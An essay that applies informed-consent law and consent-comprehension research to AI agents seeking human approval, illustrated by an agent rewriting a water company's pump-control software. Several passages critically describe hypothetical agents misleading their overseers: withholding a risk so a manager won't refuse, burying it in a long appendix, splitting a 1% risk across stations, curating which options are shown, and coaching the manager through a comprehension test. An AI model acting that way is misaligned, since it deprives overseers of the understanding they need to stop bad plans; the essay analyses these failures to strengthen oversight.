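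The judges also held that no percentage can mark the point where a risk becomes material. They listed considerations besides probability, including the effect on the patient's life, how much the patient wants the benefit, and the risks of the alternatives. The results of earlier cases fit this ruling, including the five in the table below, which the D.C. Circuit collected.

| Case | Undisclosed risk | Chance | Result |
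|---|---|---|---|
| *Montgomery* | Shoulder dystocia | 9–10% | Disclosure required |
| *Bowers v. Talmage* | Death, paralysis or other injury | 3% | Disclosure required |
| *Yeates v. Harms* | Loss of an eye | 1.5% | Doctor not liable |
| *Scott v. Wilson* | Loss of hearing | 1% | Disclosure required |
| *Canterbury* | Paralysis | About 1% | Left to the jury |
| *Sidaway* | Spinal cord damage | Under 1% | Doctor not liable |
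| *Starnes v. Taylor* | Perforated oesophagus | 0.2–0.4% | Doctor not liable |
| *Rogers* | Inflammation that can blind the good eye | 1 in 14,000 | Disclosure required |
| *Stottlemire v. Cawood* | Aplastic anaemia, a failure of the bone marrow | 1 in 800,000 | Doctor not liable |

These results measure materiality only roughly, since the courts did not all use the same test and a doctor can win for other reasons. Even so, it would be hard to find a cutoff in the third column that matches the results in the fourth. Doctors and patients may also disagree about what a percentage means. In *Wyatt v. Curtis* (2003), an English case about chickenpox in pregnancy, Lord Justice Sedley said that a doctor might dismiss a 1% risk of an abnormality in the baby, while the mother might notice that it had roughly doubled the risk she already faced.

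According to the UK Supreme Court, a doctor should aim for a conversation that leaves the patient able to decide. The doctor does not fulfil this duty by "bombarding the patient with technical information", and certainly not by just demanding a signature on a form. An AI agent can write a forty-page risk appendix in a minute. If the 1% chance of a supply failure is on page 31, the agent has recorded the risk but has not disclosed it in the sense that *Montgomery* requires.

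### When a doctor may stay silent

The emergency rule that protected the surgeon in *Marshall v. Curry* also excuses a doctor from discussing risks with a patient who cannot decide, though Robinson expected doctors to try to get a relative's consent if there was time. Patients can also waive the information by making clear that they would rather not discuss the risks, much as people ignore the leaflet that comes with their medicine. The UK Supreme Court noted that telling whether a patient feels this way takes no medical expertise, so the profession cannot assume that all patients do.

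The most troublesome exception is therapeutic privilege, which lets a doctor withhold a risk if hearing about it would seriously harm the patient's health. A Hippocratic text advised physicians to reveal nothing about a patient's condition because many patients had got worse after hearing it. Robinson accepted the privilege for patients who would become too ill or distraught to decide rationally, but he saw that it might "devour the disclosure rule itself". He therefore held that a doctor may not stay silent merely because the patient might refuse treatment, and that the doctor must produce evidence that the privilege applies. Spence's claim did not qualify because he had offered only an opinion about patients in general. McLellan's policy could not qualify either, since its purpose was to stop women from choosing caesareans.

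Justice Gaudron, who wrote separately in *Rogers*, would have narrowed the privilege further, to medical emergencies and to patients whose ability to receive, understand or evaluate the information was in doubt.

Emergencies and waivers have clear counterparts in approving AI actions. An agent may have to shut a valve before it can reach anyone, and a manager may ask not to hear about risks below a certain cost. Therapeutic privilege has no obvious counterpart, since hearing about a risk in pumping software will not harm the manager's health. An agent that withholds a risk because the manager would then refuse is doing what McLellan did, even if the refusal would be a mistake.

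### Objections to the patient's standard

Lord Kerr and Lord Reed, who wrote the main judgment in *Montgomery*, recorded four objections to their rule. One was that some patients would rather trust their doctors than hear everything that could go wrong. The judges had already dealt with this by allowing patients to decline the information. Another was that appointments are too short to discuss risks properly. They answered that the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, had long required something similar, and that a legal duty would make hurried or reluctant doctors stop and discuss the risks. They added that healthcare in other countries with the same rule had "presumably adjusted". This last point is rather weak because they cited no evidence about what had happened to appointments there.

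Another objection was that doctors might practise defensively and patients might sue more. The judges thought that patients who had knowingly accepted a danger might be less likely to blame the doctor than those who had left the decision to him. This is plausible, but only a prediction. The judges conceded more to the objection that the outcomes of cases would be unpredictable. In the House of Lords, Bridge had called the reasonable patient test "so imprecise as to be almost meaningless", because each judge would decide what counted as significant. Kerr and Reed accepted that *Bolam* had been more predictable, but said that some uncertainty was tolerable if it spared patients risks they would have chosen to avoid. Their more fundamental answer to all these objections was that respect for patients' dignity requires disclosure.

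Bridge also worried that patients might give a remote risk too much weight once the doctor has volunteered it. I do not think the later judgments fully answer this, because they leave it to doctors to explain how remote a risk is, and some patients will still misjudge it.

Unpredictability would be a bigger nuisance for an AI agent that makes many requests a day, but the company can tell the agent in advance which outcomes it always wants to hear about, such as anything that could interrupt the water supply or that staff could not undo. Surgeons rarely have such a list. The list would make the agent's reports more predictable, as long as the agent did not treat everything missing from it as immaterial.

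### Sorting the facts about the pumping stations

In the water company example, the reasonable person is a competent operations manager, who knows more about pumps than most patients know about the spine. Suppose the agent has found five things it could mention about its rewrite of the control software.

| Fact | Material? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| There is a 1% chance of a supply failure lasting over a day | Yes | The harm would be severe, and the benefit is only a lower energy bill |
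| Such a failure would probably begin at the station that serves the hospital | Yes | This makes the harm much worse, and the manager could not guess it from the percentage |
| There is a 30% chance that the next energy report will arrive a day late | No | The harm is likely but trivial |
| New software sometimes contains faults | No | Any competent manager knows this already |
| There is a 1-in-5,000 chance of losing a week of water-quality records | Yes, for this manager | A regulator is auditing those records, and the manager has twice told the agent about the audit |

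If the agent reported only risks of 1% or more, it would disclose the risk of a late energy report but not the risk of losing the records. Most companies could ignore the loss of the records, so that risk is material here only under the second limb of the test.

The agent could also make the supply failure look negligible without stating anything false, by dividing the 1% risk among the 40 stations and reporting a 0.025% risk at each. Robinson's phrase "cluster of risks" rules this out, because the manager is approving the whole installation and needs to know the combined risk.

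### What the discloser has to know

To sort facts like these, the agent must know what the manager cares about. Robinson wrote that doctors cannot know exactly what a patient would consider important, but that their training and experience let them sense how a reasonable patient would react. Doctors also have bodies and families of their own, so they understand without training why someone would dread paralysis. An AI agent has to rely on what it has learned about people. That may be enough to model a reasonable manager, since managers have written a great deal about their worries, but the agent may miss concerns specific to one company.

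However, the second limb could make an agent's duty wider than a doctor's, because it covers what the discloser *should* know. Rogers saw Whitaker at two consultations before she agreed to surgery. An agent with access to ten years of a company's emails and minutes has much less excuse for overlooking an unusual concern.

The test also works only if the discloser can describe the important consequences in terms of things the listener already cares about. The D.C. Circuit dismissed doubts about this, saying that a doctor need not give "a short medical education". In its view, a plain account of the options, goals and risks would do, and nearly every patient could follow it at least roughly. That is true of paralysis, which Canterbury could understand and want to avoid without knowing what a vertebral arch was. Courts can divide the work between experts and juries for the same reason. A surgeon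 can testify that 1% of patients lose the use of their legs, and a jury can judge how much that would matter to someone.

Much of what can go wrong with control software is equally easy to describe once someone translates it into plain language. The manager may not understand "the control loops are now coupled" but will understand "a fault at one station can now spread to the other 39." Pumping stations are an easy case because nearly everything important about them concerns water, money or safety.

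Other proposals may be harder to explain. Suppose an agent asks a laboratory to approve a new way of training another AI model, and foresees that the training will change how the model weighs its goals in a way that people have no word or familiar comparison for. The agent could warn that the model "may behave differently", but that would be about as useful as telling Canterbury that surgery is serious. Or it could try to teach the laboratory's director the missing concept, which might take months. Whether a risk is material depends on what a reasonable person would think of it after a warning, and here the agent cannot give a warning that the director would understand. The test then has no answer, even if the agent is honest. The director may also be unable to check whether it is.

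## Which alternatives must be offered, and whether disclosure would have changed the choice

Whether a risk is worth taking depends on what else the patient could do. Accepting a 1% chance of paralysis may be reasonable if the only other choice is constant pain, but foolish if tablets would work as well. *Montgomery* therefore required doctors to mention reasonable alternatives along with material risks, but left open who decides whether an alternative is reasonable. Courts also have to judge whether the missing information would have changed the patient's decision, though nobody can observe what the patient would have chosen with it.

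### Ten possible treatments

The UK Supreme Court decided who judges which alternative treatments a doctor must discuss in *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023). Neil McCulloch, aged 39, entered a Scottish hospital in March 2012 with severe chest pains and vomiting. Tests suggested pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart, and showed fluid in the sac. He improved and went home, but returned two days later. Colleagues asked Dr Labinjoh, a consultant cardiologist, to help interpret a heart scan, and she also went to see him. He looked much better and told her that he had no chest pain. She did not prescribe an anti-inflammatory drug such as ibuprofen, or discuss one with him, because he was not in pain and the diagnosis was uncertain. He went home three days later and died the next day when the fluid compressed his heart.

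McCulloch's family argued that if Labinjoh had mentioned the drug, he would have taken it and lived. Their expert said that doctors usually prescribed it even to patients without pain, since reducing the inflammation would reduce the fluid. The health board's expert saw no benefit unless the patient was in pain, and thought McCulloch's stomach trouble was a reason not to prescribe it. The trial judge found neither view unreasonable.

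The family's barrister, Robert Weir, accepted that the profession should decide which treatments a doctor ought to know about. He argued that a court should decide which of those the doctor had to disclose, mainly by asking what a reasonable patient, or this particular patient, would consider significant. Lord Hamblen and Lord Burrows, who wrote the judgment, called this "beguiling but flawed". They held that the professional standard governs both questions, so Labinjoh was not negligent.

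They illustrated the rule with a diagnosis with ten possible treatments. The doctor judges that only four are reasonable, and a responsible body of doctors would support that judgment. The doctor must then tell the patient about all four, not just the one the doctor prefers, and explain their advantages, disadvantages and material risks. If having no treatment is also reasonable, the doctor must tell the patient about that too. The doctor need not mention the other six, even if the doctor knows that another responsible body of doctors would recommend one of them.

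Hamblen and Burrows thought this followed from earlier cases, and the doctors' regulator and trade union both stressed clinical judgment. The two judges also feared the practical effects of Weir's rule. A doctor might have to describe a common drug that the patient's other illness made dangerous. Patients might hear about so many treatments that they would choose badly. Because doctors could not predict which options a court would pick out with hindsight, they might list every option to be safe.

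### Who should narrow the list

Heywood and Miola (2025), in *Back to the future*, argue that the court in *McCulloch* confused finding alternatives, which takes medical training, with deciding whether to tell the patient about them, which does not. Under the ruling, they write, doctors can "curate" what patients know. A patient who asks about a treatment is entitled to an answer, but few patients can ask about one they have never heard of. McCulloch was not told about ibuprofen, which he could have bought without a prescription.

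Heywood and Miola suspect that even Nadine Montgomery might have lost under this rule if her doctor had mentioned the risk of shoulder dystocia but not the option of a caesarean. Hamblen and Burrows wrote that no responsible body of doctors denied that a caesarean was a reasonable alternative, but experts at her trial had supported the decision not to offer one.

Defenders of the ruling point out that judges can reject a professional opinion that has no logical basis. Guildhall Chambers' *Back to the drawing board for patient autonomy* (2023) cites this safeguard as a reason to doubt that the decision signals a return to paternalism. Heywood and Miola reply that judges very rarely find medical opinion illogical, since most doctors can produce some evidence for what they did. Tan's *Medical negligence and disclosure of alternative treatments* (2024) quotes another defence from the legal scholar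 Kumaralingam Amirthalingam, that respecting patients' autonomy does not give them freedom of choice. The website Mental Capacity Law and Policy similarly suggests reading the decision as making consent a joint exercise between the doctor, an expert in medicine, and the patient, an expert in their own life.

These defences explain why doctors need not provide treatments they think unsuitable, but they are less convincing as reasons for not mentioning those treatments. Although Labinjoh did not consider draining the fluid with a needle a reasonable treatment for McCulloch, she had discussed it with him and advised against it. She could have done the same with ibuprofen. The court's worry about long lists is more serious, but it hardly applies to a single treatment that the doctor knows respected colleagues would use.

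A later case shows that the professional standard can still help patients. *Extracting Informed Consent* (Leitch, 2024) describes *Winterbotham v. Shahrak*, in which a dentist competently removed a wisdom tooth but damaged a nerve. He had not told the patient about the option of removing only the crown, which carried no risk to the nerve but might require a second procedure. He did not perform that operation himself, but the judge held that he should have mentioned it because the patient could have gone elsewhere. This partly answers Heywood and Miola's objection that doctors might omit treatments they lack the training or equipment to provide. But both experts in *Winterbotham* agreed that the alternative was reasonable. When doctors disagree about an alternative, as they did over McCulloch's treatment, the patient may never hear of the disagreement.

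### Would the patient have refused?

Patients who sue after an injury tend to believe that a warning would have stopped them. In *Canterbury*, Judge Robinson thought their testimony was little more than a guess, influenced by the harm they had suffered. He therefore asked whether a prudent person in the patient's position would have declined the treatment if adequately informed. This objective test protects doctors from hindsight, but it disadvantages patients with unusual preferences. Someone who dreads surgery might have refused an operation that most sensible people would accept. Robinson recognised a patient's right to make an imprudent choice, but under his test patients cannot recover damages for losing that choice unless a prudent person would also have refused.

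English judges use a subjective test, which asks what this patient would have done. In practice they check the answer against an objective test, which asks what a reasonable patient would have done. Clarke (2025) did this in *Julia Tosh v Vivek Gupta*. Tosh had surgery for haemorrhoids and suffered a severe form of a complication that affects fewer than 1% of patients. She testified that she would have chosen other treatments if the surgeon had discussed them. Clarke found that he had discussed them, which was enough to decide the case, but she also doubted that Tosh would have refused surgery. Tosh had read a leaflet on the risks and alternatives and asked about neither, and her long letter of complaint did not say that anyone had failed to mention them. When little besides the patient's word supports a claim, the subjective test can therefore produce much the same result as the objective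 one.

The injury may also destroy the best evidence of what the patient would have chosen. *HQA v Newcastle-upon-Tyne Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust* (Webb, 2025) concerned whether a woman of 25 would have postponed heart surgery to get a second opinion. The operation had left her with a brain injury, and her husband had to bring the case for her. Before the surgery, she had signed a form that put her risk of death at about 20%. The surgeon thought this was too high and had her sign another that put it at 5–10%. He said he tore up the first form because he thought keeping both might cause confusion.

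### The same operation on another day

The usual tests suit a patient who would have refused outright, but the patient in *Chester v. Afshar* (2004) did not claim that. Mr Afshar operated on Miss Chester's spine three days after first seeing her, without warning her of a small risk of serious nerve damage, and the damage occurred. If he had warned her, she would have postponed the operation to consult other people but might well have had it later. The risk would have been the same on any day and with any surgeon.

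The House of Lords found for Chester by three votes to two. Lord Hope, in a passage that Clarke quotes, accepted that conventional principles of causation could not justify this. Chester would probably have escaped injury on another day, because the risk was small and random, but Afshar's silence had not made the operation more dangerous. Lord Hoffmann, who dissented, compared her to a gambler who says that if he had known the odds at roulette he would have come back next week. Hope relied instead on policy, reasoning that patients who find a decision hard most need a warning, and that the duty to warn would be "a hollow one" if only those who would certainly have refused could recover damages.

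| Test | Question | Who benefits | Who may lose out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Would a prudent person in the patient's position have declined? | Doctors facing claims shaped by hindsight | Patients who would have made an unusual choice |
| Subjective | Would this patient have declined? | Patients with their own priorities | Patients who have only their word to offer |
| *Chester* | Would the patient at least have postponed the operation? | Patients who needed time to decide | Doctors whose silence did not increase the risk |

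Later judges have applied *Chester* narrowly. *Informed Consent: Who knows what's best?* (Upadhyay and Holme, 2026) says the Court of Appeal treats it as a modification of the ordinary rule, so patients must still prove that they would not have had the operation when they did. The judge in *Winterbotham* also endorsed an Australian rule that the undisclosed risk that occurred must be the one that would have changed the patient's mind.

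### When an AI agent writes the list

An AI agent that asks for approval usually also chooses which alternatives to present. Suppose the water company's agent finds ten ways to cut the energy bill but shows the manager only three options: rewriting the control software at all 40 stations at once, doing it over a month, or leaving it alone. The manager chooses the month. The agent has disclosed the 1% risk of a supply failure, but has left out a six-month trial at one station and a cheaper electricity contract that would save nearly as much money. Although everything it told the manager is true, the agent made most of the decision itself by choosing which options to show.

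Under *McCulloch*, the company would ask whether a responsible body of control engineers would have left out the trial. This test works as long as engineers can identify and judge the main options. If the agent's software becomes too complex, they may know that a trial is possible but not whether one station's results would predict anything about the other 39. Eventually the best option may be one that no engineer would have thought of, and the whole profession would be like a patient who cannot ask about a treatment she has never heard of. Copies of the agent could not replace the engineers, since they would probably share its mistakes, and if the company used a different AI system, it would have to decide whether to trust that one.

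Weir's argument is stronger under these conditions. The court let doctors narrow the list partly because other doctors could judge whether they had done so responsibly. If nobody can judge that about the agent, the company has little reason to defer to it and might do better to ask what the manager would want to know. But the court's worry about long lists also becomes more serious, because an agent might generate thousands of options.

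The company could address this by deciding in advance which kinds of option every request must include, such as doing nothing, waiting, and a smaller trial that staff can reverse. A manager who cannot read the code can still check whether the list includes a trial. The agent could also group rejected options by the reason for rejecting them, so that the manager can distinguish judgments they may dispute, such as "too expensive", from technical claims, such as "would overload the pumps". Similarly, under the British Medical Association's 2025 guidance, which Upadhyay and Holme describe, doctors who decline to give a treatment that a patient requests should explain why and mention the option of a second opinion.

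An agent could still offer a trial so badly designed that nobody would choose it. The manager's best protection may be the option of doing nothing, because the company already knows how its present software behaves. That protection is weaker when doing nothing is dangerous, as it would be during a power failure.

### Proving what a manager would have done

If the supply fails, the manager may say they would have chosen the trial had they known about it. The company can restrict the agent without settling whether that is true, because the agent left out an option it had to include. But the answer might matter in a claim against the agent's supplier, or in deciding whether to blame the manager.

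The company could collect better evidence than most patients have. To help answer the subjective question, the manager could write down beforehand which risks they would refuse. Afterwards, the company could approximate the objective test without hindsight by showing the complete proposal to several other managers who do not know what happened. It should also keep every draft of the agent's request, so that an estimate that is later changed is not lost like the first form in *HQA*.

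Postponement would matter less than it did in *Chester*. The patient's injury there was a matter of chance, so an operation on another day would probably have gone well. The agent's 1% may instead be a measure of its uncertainty about whether the code contains a fault. A fault that exists today will still exist next week, so waiting helps only if someone finds it in the meantime.

The hardest case is a fact that the person approving could not have understood, like the change in a model's goals that the laboratory's director had no concept for. Whether the director would have approved after hearing about the change may depend on how the agent explained it, and a sufficiently capable agent might be able to get either answer. Asking what a prudent director would have decided does not help, because a prudent director would not understand the change either. An easier question is whether the director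 would have approved if the agent had admitted leaving out something important because it could not explain it. The laboratory can settle that before any request arrives by deciding whether such an admission means automatic refusal.

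## Whether people understand what they agree to

A patient may take in very little even when a doctor explains every material risk and reasonable alternative. *Montgomery* requires more than a signature, but judges only see the cases that went wrong, often years later. Researchers have instead questioned thousands of people who had consented, mostly to take part in clinical trials. Nearly all of them had the capacity to understand what they were told, but many had not understood it.

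### What people in clinical trials know

Trial participants have particular trouble understanding randomization and placebos. Randomization means that chance decides which treatment each participant gets. A placebo is a dummy treatment that some participants get so that researchers can compare it with the real one. Tam, Huy and colleagues (2015), in *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades*, pooled 103 studies covering 135 groups of participants. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska (2021), in *The reality of informed consent*, were more selective, keeping 14 of the 4,263 articles they found and leaving out any study that only asked people whether they felt informed.

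| What participants had to know | Average share who knew it (Tam and colleagues) | Lowest share in any group (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska) |
|---|---|---|
| They could withdraw at any time | 75.8% | 63% |
| Taking part was voluntary | 74.7% | 21% |
| The risks and side effects | 67.0% | 7% |
| What a placebo is | 53.3% | 13% |
| Chance would decide their treatment | 52.1% | 10% |

On average, people knew their rights in a trial better than they knew what the trial might do to them. The 67% figure for risks overstates their understanding, since only 54.9% of participants could name even one risk. Understanding also varied widely between places. In a malaria vaccine trial in Mali, only 7% of participants knew about the side effects, though researchers questioned them within two days of consent. In the same trial, 85% of urban participants knew that taking part was voluntary, but only 21% of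 rural participants did.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials*, repeated the analysis with 117 studies and over 22,000 participants, and found that 39.4% understood randomization and 4.8% understood placebos. The drop in the placebo figure from the earlier analysis probably owes more to how the two teams combined very uneven studies than to a real decline in understanding over a decade. Neither analysis gives much reason to think that people understand trials better than they used to. Tam and colleagues found no significant gain on any item over 30 years. They could not tell whether participants had reached their limit, trials had become more complicated, researchers had made too little effort, or their own statistics were too weak to detect a gain.

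Newer studies have similar results. *Knowledge and understanding of information after taking decision to participate or not* (2025) describes 80 men invited to join a trial comparing surgery with radiotherapy for prostate cancer. Over 80% understood that the trial compared two treatments, but fewer than half gave correct answers about its risks or its unproven nature. *Supporting recruitment into complex trials* (2026) covers a trial of a back pain treatment in which researchers interviewed three patients and found that one was unaware of having agreed to take part.

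### Feeling informed

Patients are poor judges of how much they have understood. One of the studies in Pietrzykowski and Smilowska's review tested 105 rheumatology patients in Argentina. About 51% rated their own knowledge of the trial as high, but only 14% scored high on the questionnaire, and 28% scored low. Most of them said they had read the whole consent form.

Tănase, Cosoroabă and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Informed Consent*, found a weaker form of the same problem in Romania. They gave 275 adults a description of an imaginary diagnostic procedure, followed by eight questions. Participants did well, averaging 6.81 correct answers, though most were university-educated and none was facing the procedure. The correlation between their scores and how well they thought they had understood was only 0.35, where 1 would be a perfect match. A doctor therefore learns rather little when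 a patient answers yes to "Do you understand?" Some patients also won't admit that they don't understand. In a Canadian study, 10% of participants said they had been afraid to ask questions.

Not all these numbers apply to ordinary medicine. Many of the worst scores are for understanding randomization and placebos, which a patient having a hernia repaired does not need to know about. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska argue that ordinary patients probably understand no more than trial participants, and may understand less, because researchers tend to explain more thoroughly. This is plausible for the understanding of risks.

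Most of the questionnaires also tested memory, and one study questioned some participants five years after they had consented. A person can understand a risk and weigh it sensibly but forget it by the following week, or remember the figure "1%" without knowing whether that is a lot. Tam and colleagues found that people tested later were less likely to be able to name a risk. People also did worse on several items when they had to answer in their own words, probably because multiple-choice questions let them guess. Even when an Italian study let participants look at the form, the share of correct answers about the trial's benefits ranged from about a third to 97%, depending on whether they had found the right passage.

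### Mistaking research for treatment

A participant may remember most of the form and still misunderstand what the trial is for. A doctor chooses the drug and dose that suit the patient, whereas a researcher follows a fixed plan so that the results will be comparable. The therapeutic misconception is a participant's mistaken belief that the study is designed around their own treatment. *Expression of therapeutic misconception amongst Egyptians* traces the term to Paul Appelbaum and colleagues, who introduced it in 1982 after interviewing psychiatric patients in clinical trials. Some people with the misconception think the researchers will adjust the treatment to their needs, and others expect to benefit more than is reasonable.

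Horng and Grady proposed a separate term, therapeutic misestimation, for getting the odds wrong. According to *Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research*, they thought therapeutic misconception was always an ethical problem, while the importance of a misestimation depended on its size and the patient's circumstances.

Researchers measure the misconception through interviews or by asking participants to agree or disagree with statements. Millum and Bromwich (2021), in *Informed Consent: What Must Be Disclosed and What Must Be Understood?*, cite a 2001 survey of American cancer patients in trials, in which 29% agreed that researchers had already proved their trial's treatment was the best for their type of cancer, and another 40% were unsure. Some 64% did not recognise that the trial carried risks beyond those of standard treatment. Tam and colleagues estimated that 62.4% of participants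 did not have the misconception, but they defined the misconception as not realising that success was uncertain, which is closer to a misestimation.

Explaining why trials work as they do seems to help people understand them. *Reducing therapeutic misconception* (2017) describes an experiment in which 154 people considered hypothetical trials. Those who received a scientific explanation scored 24.9 on a scale of therapeutic misconception, compared with 30.9 for the others. About half of each group was willing to join, with no significant difference between them. This is some evidence against the fear, which Lord Diplock and Dr McLellan shared in different forms, that fuller information mainly puts people off.

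### What improves understanding

The oldest remedies for poor understanding are clearer forms and longer conversations. Nishimura, Carey and colleagues (2013), in *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process*, reviewed 54 methods tested in randomized trials, including videos, rewritten forms, extended discussions and quizzes with feedback. Tam and colleagues, summarising a meta-analysis of such methods, report that better forms and extended discussions significantly improved understanding but multimedia did not.

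Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*, measured how much a better form can improve understanding. They took a 21-page form that a drug company had used in a trial of a stroke drug. They cut it to 14 pages, with simpler words and tables of the risks, and also made a three-page version. Each of 334 American adults read one version online and then answered 14 questions without looking back.

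| Form | Words | Average score | Could name the drug's most common risk | Felt well informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 pages | 7,080 | 65.7% | 31.1% | 93.2% |
| 14 pages | 3,941 | 79.3% | 68.2% | 96.2% |
| 3 pages | 1,376 | 69.3% | 57.3% | 95.9% |

Readers of the medium form scored nearly 14 percentage points higher than readers of the original, or about two more correct answers. The shortest form did no better overall than the longest, so a form can be cut too much. The figures in the last column hardly differ between forms, although more than two-thirds of those who read the long form could not name the drug's most common risk. None of these readers was ill or deciding whether to join a real trial, and none had the conversation with staff that normally accompanies a form.

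Conversation may help people more when they find any form difficult. Mantell, writing for SciDev.Net, describes a study in Haiti in which a social worker used visual props to explain a trial in depth. Of the participants who had this help, 80% passed a comprehension test, and the researchers concluded that the usual single meeting might not be enough. *Understanding trial designs and acceptability of participation in an HIV vaccine trial* (2026) similarly reports that African participants who had struggled with randomization and placebos could explain both after repeated sessions.

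In teach-back, the doctor asks the patient to explain the procedure in their own words, corrects any mistakes and asks again. This resembles the quizzes with feedback in Nishimura and colleagues' review, and it lets the doctor find out what to repeat. But repetition does not work for everyone. Millum and Bromwich mention a study of consent to biobanks, which store tissue for research, in which a third of potential participants still did not understand all the important facts after reviewing them and taking a second test.

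Language models can answer patients' questions when doctors lack the time. Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues (2026) reviewed 33 studies in *Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI*, though only a few were randomized trials with patients. In one, patients who could question GPT-3 about coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries, understood its risks significantly better than those who had only the usual talk with a doctor. In another, men talked to GPT-4 before seeing a doctor about a vasectomy. Their doctors rated their understanding at 8.8 on average, compared with 6.7 for men who had not used GPT-4, and the consultations were about three minutes shorter. The second result is weaker evidence because it relies on the doctors' impressions.

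A third trial found that patients were less anxious about knee replacement after using ChatGPT. That may be because they understood the operation better, or because of ChatGPT's tone. In another study in the review, AI-written leaflets about pain drugs were more positive than the standard leaflets and also harder to read. Current models are years ahead of the ones in these trials and probably explain things better, but that doesn't necessarily mean they give patients a more accurate idea of the dangers.

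Simpler wording alone does not ensure that patients understand what they agree to. According to the 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, GPT-4 lowered the typical reading level of consent forms at 15 hospitals from university to about ninth grade. But when researchers in Korea had a model simplify information about liver surgery, reviewers thought the descriptions of risks got worse. None of the review's studies of AI-edited forms showed that patients understood more. In *Empowering Patient Autonomy*, Allen, Levy and Wilkinson (2025) propose using a model to find misunderstandings as well as to explain. After talking to the patient, the model would send the doctor a report of possible gaps in understanding, which the doctor would discuss with the patient before accepting consent.

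### Whether valid consent requires understanding

The usual view is that patients must understand everything a doctor has to disclose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the informed patient as one who "understands fully all that has been disclosed", and the Belmont Report, a founding document of American research ethics, makes researchers responsible for checking comprehension. By that standard, a large share of the people in these studies never gave valid consent. Sensible defenders of this view require less than full understanding. Encyclopedia.com's *Informed Consent: II. Meaning and Elements* limits the requirement to material risks, and patients would presumably need only a rough idea of how likely and how bad those risks are.

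Even so, nobody has halted the trials. In the biobank study, a panel of experts agreed on the facts that people had to understand, then learned how many people would fail. On several items, over 30% of the experts were unwilling to exclude people who failed. Either the experts backed away from the requirement when they saw the results, or they had never fully believed in it.

Sreenivasan (2007), in *Does Informed Consent to Research Require Comprehension?*, rejects the requirement that participants understand what they agree to. He argues that the usual view mistakes an ideal for a minimum standard, places the whole burden of comprehension on researchers, and would end many ethical studies. Bromwich (2014), in *Understanding, interests and informed consent*, reconstructs his reasoning as follows. Understanding a trial's risks and benefits is meant to let people protect their own interests.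 Suppose an independent committee has approved a trial that is a good bet for each participant, even ignoring any benefit to future patients. A participant who misunderstands the odds is then no worse protected than one who understands them, so the misunderstanding should not invalidate their consent.

Bromwich replies that hardly any trials fit this description. Even a comparison of two standard treatments usually involves extra blood tests, scans or biopsies, which add risk and don't benefit the participant. In the few trials that do fit, participants who believe the study serves their own treatment are right, so there is no misconception to excuse. Sreenivasan also thought that if we accept an ignorant refusal, we should accept ignorant consent to a trial that is good for the person. Bromwich answers that refusal changes no one's rights, while consent lets someone do what would otherwise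 be wrong. This is a good reply, and it explains why doctors can respect a badly informed refusal without having to act on badly informed consent.

Bromwich did accept Sreenivasan's suggestion that disclosure and understanding are separate requirements, and she and Millum later built their own theory on it. They compare two imaginary drug trials. In both, the researcher tells the participant about risks A and B and adds that there may be unknown ones. The first researcher knows of no other risks, but the second knows about risk C and doesn't disclose it. Participants in both trials understand the same things, yet only the first consent seems valid, so the fault in the second must lie in what the researcher did.

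On Millum and Bromwich's account, disclosure is meant to stop one person from controlling another's decision by controlling the facts. Researchers must disclose information they have if they have reason to think it is relevant and judge that the participant would expect to hear it. Participants need to understand much less. They must know that someone is asking for their consent, how to give or refuse it, and what they would be permitting. A patient who says yes to a blood draw because he misheard the request as a question about the traffic has not consented. But a person can validly consent to lend a friend a car without knowing why the friend wants it, or to take an experimental drug whose risks nobody knows.

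The rule in *Chatterton* draws a similar distinction, but Millum and Bromwich are stricter about undisclosed risks. They hold that a researcher invalidates the consent by withholding, out of kindness, a risk that would have changed the participant's decision, whereas an English court would normally treat the omission as negligence.

Opponents reply that a theory this permissive defeats the purpose of asking. The legal scholar Alexander Capron called comprehension essential because disclosure "would otherwise be pointless". Faden and Beauchamp would also deny that people have authorized a proposal they do not substantially understand. Gutmann Koch (2024) wants the law to make doctors responsible for ensuring that patients understand the risks, benefits and alternatives. But Kaye (2020) argues in *Why ‘understanding’ of research may not be necessary for ethical emergency research* that such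 a rule would be impractical in obstetric emergencies, where there may be no time for a full explanation. *Is Consent-GPT valid?* (2025) cites evidence that laypeople care more about whether a person was able to decide than about how well informed the decision was.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Millum and Bromwich ask whether the researcher wrongs the participant by going ahead, and their answer is convincing when the participant received a clear explanation but did not take it all in. Capron and Gutmann Koch are more concerned with whether the participant made a real decision about the risks. Consent can meet Millum and Bromwich's standard and still give the participant almost no protection.

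For approvals of AI actions, protection matters more. The water company asks for its manager's approval mainly so that someone who cares about the water supply can stop a bad plan, and a manager who doesn't understand the plan can't do that. Meeting Millum and Bromwich's minimum might be enough to give the agent permission, but the company should require more. It should still adopt their rule about disclosure. They consider a researcher who explains a study in English to someone who speaks only Spanish to be as controlling as one who says nothing. An agent is controlling in the same way if it sends its manager an accurate explanation in terms it knows the manager can't follow.

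### Testing the manager's understanding

The medical results probably overestimate how well people will understand what AI agents propose. Randomization is about as simple as a coin toss. Researchers understand it completely and have had decades to practise explaining it, yet around half of participants did not grasp it. An agent's plan may be new to everyone who reads it, and its dangers may depend on unstudied interactions between parts of the software.

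The water company's manager has some advantages over a patient. They are not ill or frightened, and they know what pumping stations do. But the people who read Emanuel and colleagues' long form were not ill either, and they still got a third of the answers wrong. The manager may also have twenty other requests to deal with that day.

For a serious action, the company could require the manager to take a short test before the approval takes effect. The manager should answer in their own words, since they could guess the answers to multiple-choice questions, and should be able to consult the request, since they don't need to memorise it. Writing the questions need not take long. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* (2026) describes a study in which GPT-4 wrote comprehension questions from cancer trial forms, with over 85% agreement with human annotations.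 But the agent requesting approval should not set or mark the test, because it could coach the manager on the answers without explaining the plan.

| Question | Adequate answer | Answer that should worry the company |
|---|---|---|
| What may the agent do once you approve? | Replace the control software at all 40 stations | "Make the pumps more efficient" |
| What is the worst result it expects, and how likely is that? | A supply failure of over a day, with a 1% chance for the whole installation | "A tiny risk at each station" |
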